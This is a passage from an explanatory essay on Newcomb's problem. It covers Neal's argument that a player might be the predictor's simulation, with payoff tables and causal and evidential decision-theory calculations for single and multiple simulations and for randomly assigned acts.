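Hoang calls these calculations "counterfactual", but they use ordinary conditional probabilities. Hoang avoids the "do" operator because it requires a causal model in addition to the laws of probability. The theorem therefore measures how informative the act is, which is what EDT needs, rather than the strength of an arrow. The formula treats extra evidence the same way whether it comes from a scan of Alice's brain or a survey of her neighbours. Better statistics can raise σ² without giving her act any influence over the box.

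### A predictor who simulates you

Neal thinks statistics could never make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such details, the predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts and the room around them faster than real time, before filling the box.

Under classical physics, a perfect copy of the player would be possible in principle. Quantum physics rules this out, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. A less exact simulation might be good enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulation could closely resemble the player and still have a significant chance of choosing differently in some cases.

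Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of you would then be conscious, and its thoughts would seem to it just like yours do to you. So when you face the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box.

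The table shows what the real player receives:

| | You are real and the simulation took one box | You are real and the simulation took both | You are simulated and the real player takes one box | You are simulated and the real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box costs the real player $1,000 if you are real and gains them $1,000,000 if you are simulated. Suppose each is equally likely, and suppose that you want the real player to get the money even if you are the simulation. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is:

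½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box and causes it to do so in the ordinary way. The real player's act still has no arrow to the prediction, so the calculation uses neither backward nor logical causation. You take one box because you don't know whether your act is the simulated choice or the real one.

CDT's figure of $499,500 doesn't depend on how reliable the simulation is, since your choice has the same effects whether or not the other version of you agrees. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, because your choice also counts as evidence of what the other version does. With perfect accuracy this is twice CDT's figure because, as Neal explains, two players each gain $499,500 by choosing one box.

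Both of Neal's suppositions can be weakened a great deal. Let s be the probability that you are the simulation, and let c be how much you would then value a dollar for the real player, compared with a dollar for yourself if you are real. CDT recommends one box when:

s × c × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

If you care fully about the real player, CDT recommends one-boxing once the probability that you are the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. If that probability is 50%, you need to value the real player's money at only a tenth of a cent on the dollar. If you wouldn't care about the real player at all, you should choose as though you were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre. The simulation thinks almost exactly as the real player does and never knows that it isn't the real player. People also change from minute to minute and still care about their future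 selves.

Neal published a version of this argument in 2006 and credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with versions from 2005 and 2013. Aaronson described Newcomb's problem as "you-complete", borrowing the language of computational complexity, because a predictor must be able to reproduce you to be sure of predicting you. Lewis had considered prediction by an atom-for-atom replica in 1979, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others didn't notice that the player might be the replica.

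One objection is that the argument changes the problem, because Newcomb's player is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts this as a legitimate reading but concludes that a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible. One could also reject functionalism. If simulations have no experiences, you know that you aren't one, and Neal thinks you should treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes. An accurate predictor also may not need a conscious simulation. Many people say in advance that they would take one box and then do so, and a predictor could be right about them without reproducing their thoughts. Someone who suspects they are in a simulation might also reasonably wonder whether there is a real player or any real money. Neal sets this worry aside but admits that it would matter a great deal in practice.

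The argument also gives twins no reason to cooperate. Each twin receives a separate payoff, so even if you don't know which twin you are, you get more by defecting.

### Several simulations and choosing at random

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and follow the majority. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose the real player and all three simulations independently take one box with probability p, perhaps by using some random process. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is:

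q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real player's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. This is highest when p(1 − p) equals 1/6,000, which makes p about 0.99983. The player should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 games and one box otherwise. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, so deviating this rarely hardly ever loses the million, and it occasionally earns the real player an extra $1,000. The expected gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

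The gain is so small only because the clear box contains so little. If it held $500,000, the best probability of taking one box would be about 0.91, and choosing at random would gain about $22,000 on average.

A player who doesn't know which of the four they are can reach the same answer by using CDT. There is a 1/4 chance of being real, when taking one box loses $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, when the choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two considerations balance when:

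¼ × $1,000 = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This again makes p(1 − p) equal to 1/6,000. Neal adds that the solution is stable, because a player who considered a slightly higher or lower p would have a reason to move back.

However, always taking both boxes is stable too. If you are sure that the other versions of you will all take both, your vote can't change the majority, so taking one box can only lose you $1,000. All four versions then take both boxes and end up with $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because the simulated choice always decides what goes in the box.

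### Assigning the act at random

One test of these predictors is whether the prediction would still have matched your act if the act had been assigned to you at random. MacDermott and colleagues describe this experiment, and its result depends on how the predictor works. The table compares it with assigning a way of deciding to a single player before the predictor starts work.

| Mechanism | Does the box follow a randomly assigned act? | Does it follow a way of deciding assigned earlier? |
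|---|---|---|
| One prediction for everybody | No | No |
| Statistics about categories | No | Only if it changes the player's category |
| A scan that detects how the player decides | No | Yes |
| One simulation, with the assignment made to the real player | No | Yes |
| One simulation, with the assignment made to the simulated player | Yes | Yes |
| A signal from the future | Yes | Yes |

Two-boxers regard the middle column as decisive. In Neal's version of the smoking lesion, researchers establish that smoking is harmless by randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain and finding no difference in cancer rates. Nearly everyone accepts that such a trial would settle whether to smoke, and two-boxers think the same standard applies to the boxes.

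One-boxers can object that an assigned act isn't a choice. The predictor forecasts how people will decide, so replacing a player's decision with a coin toss removes what made the forecast accurate. If a decision is an extended process, as Viger and colleagues argue, an act that a coin imposes at the last moment isn't part of that process and so isn't the player's decision.

This objection supports using the right-hand column, which is close to what Spohn does when he evaluates an early decision. It also doesn't change the usual advice about smoking. But it doesn't support one-boxing when the predictor uses statistics. If you became a one-boxer the day before the game, your height, birthplace and education would be the same, and so would the prediction. Only an evidentialist has a reason to take one box then, and an evidentialist doesn't need the arrow. Someone who shares Hoang's reluctance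 to add causal models to probability theory will see no need for the test.

A further difficulty is that, as Neal notes, the predictor in Nozick's original story leaves the box empty if the player is going to choose at random. A player who brought a coin to carry out the test would therefore probably find the box empty, whichever way the coin fell. Neal considers this rule unmotivated and compares it to penalising players who use logarithms. Experimenters could get around it by filling the box first and then assigning the act without warning. A one-boxer might reply that the predictor would have foreseen the experimenters' coin too, but no statistics, scan or simulation of the player could achieve that.

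Even when we know exactly how the predictor works, the result can depend on how many acts the experimenters assign. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and all three would take one box. If the experimenters make one of them take both, the box still contains the million. If they make all three take both, the box is empty. CDT as Neal applies it changes one act at a time, because each version of the player chooses only for itself, whereas functional decision theory changes all of them together, because they share an algorithm.
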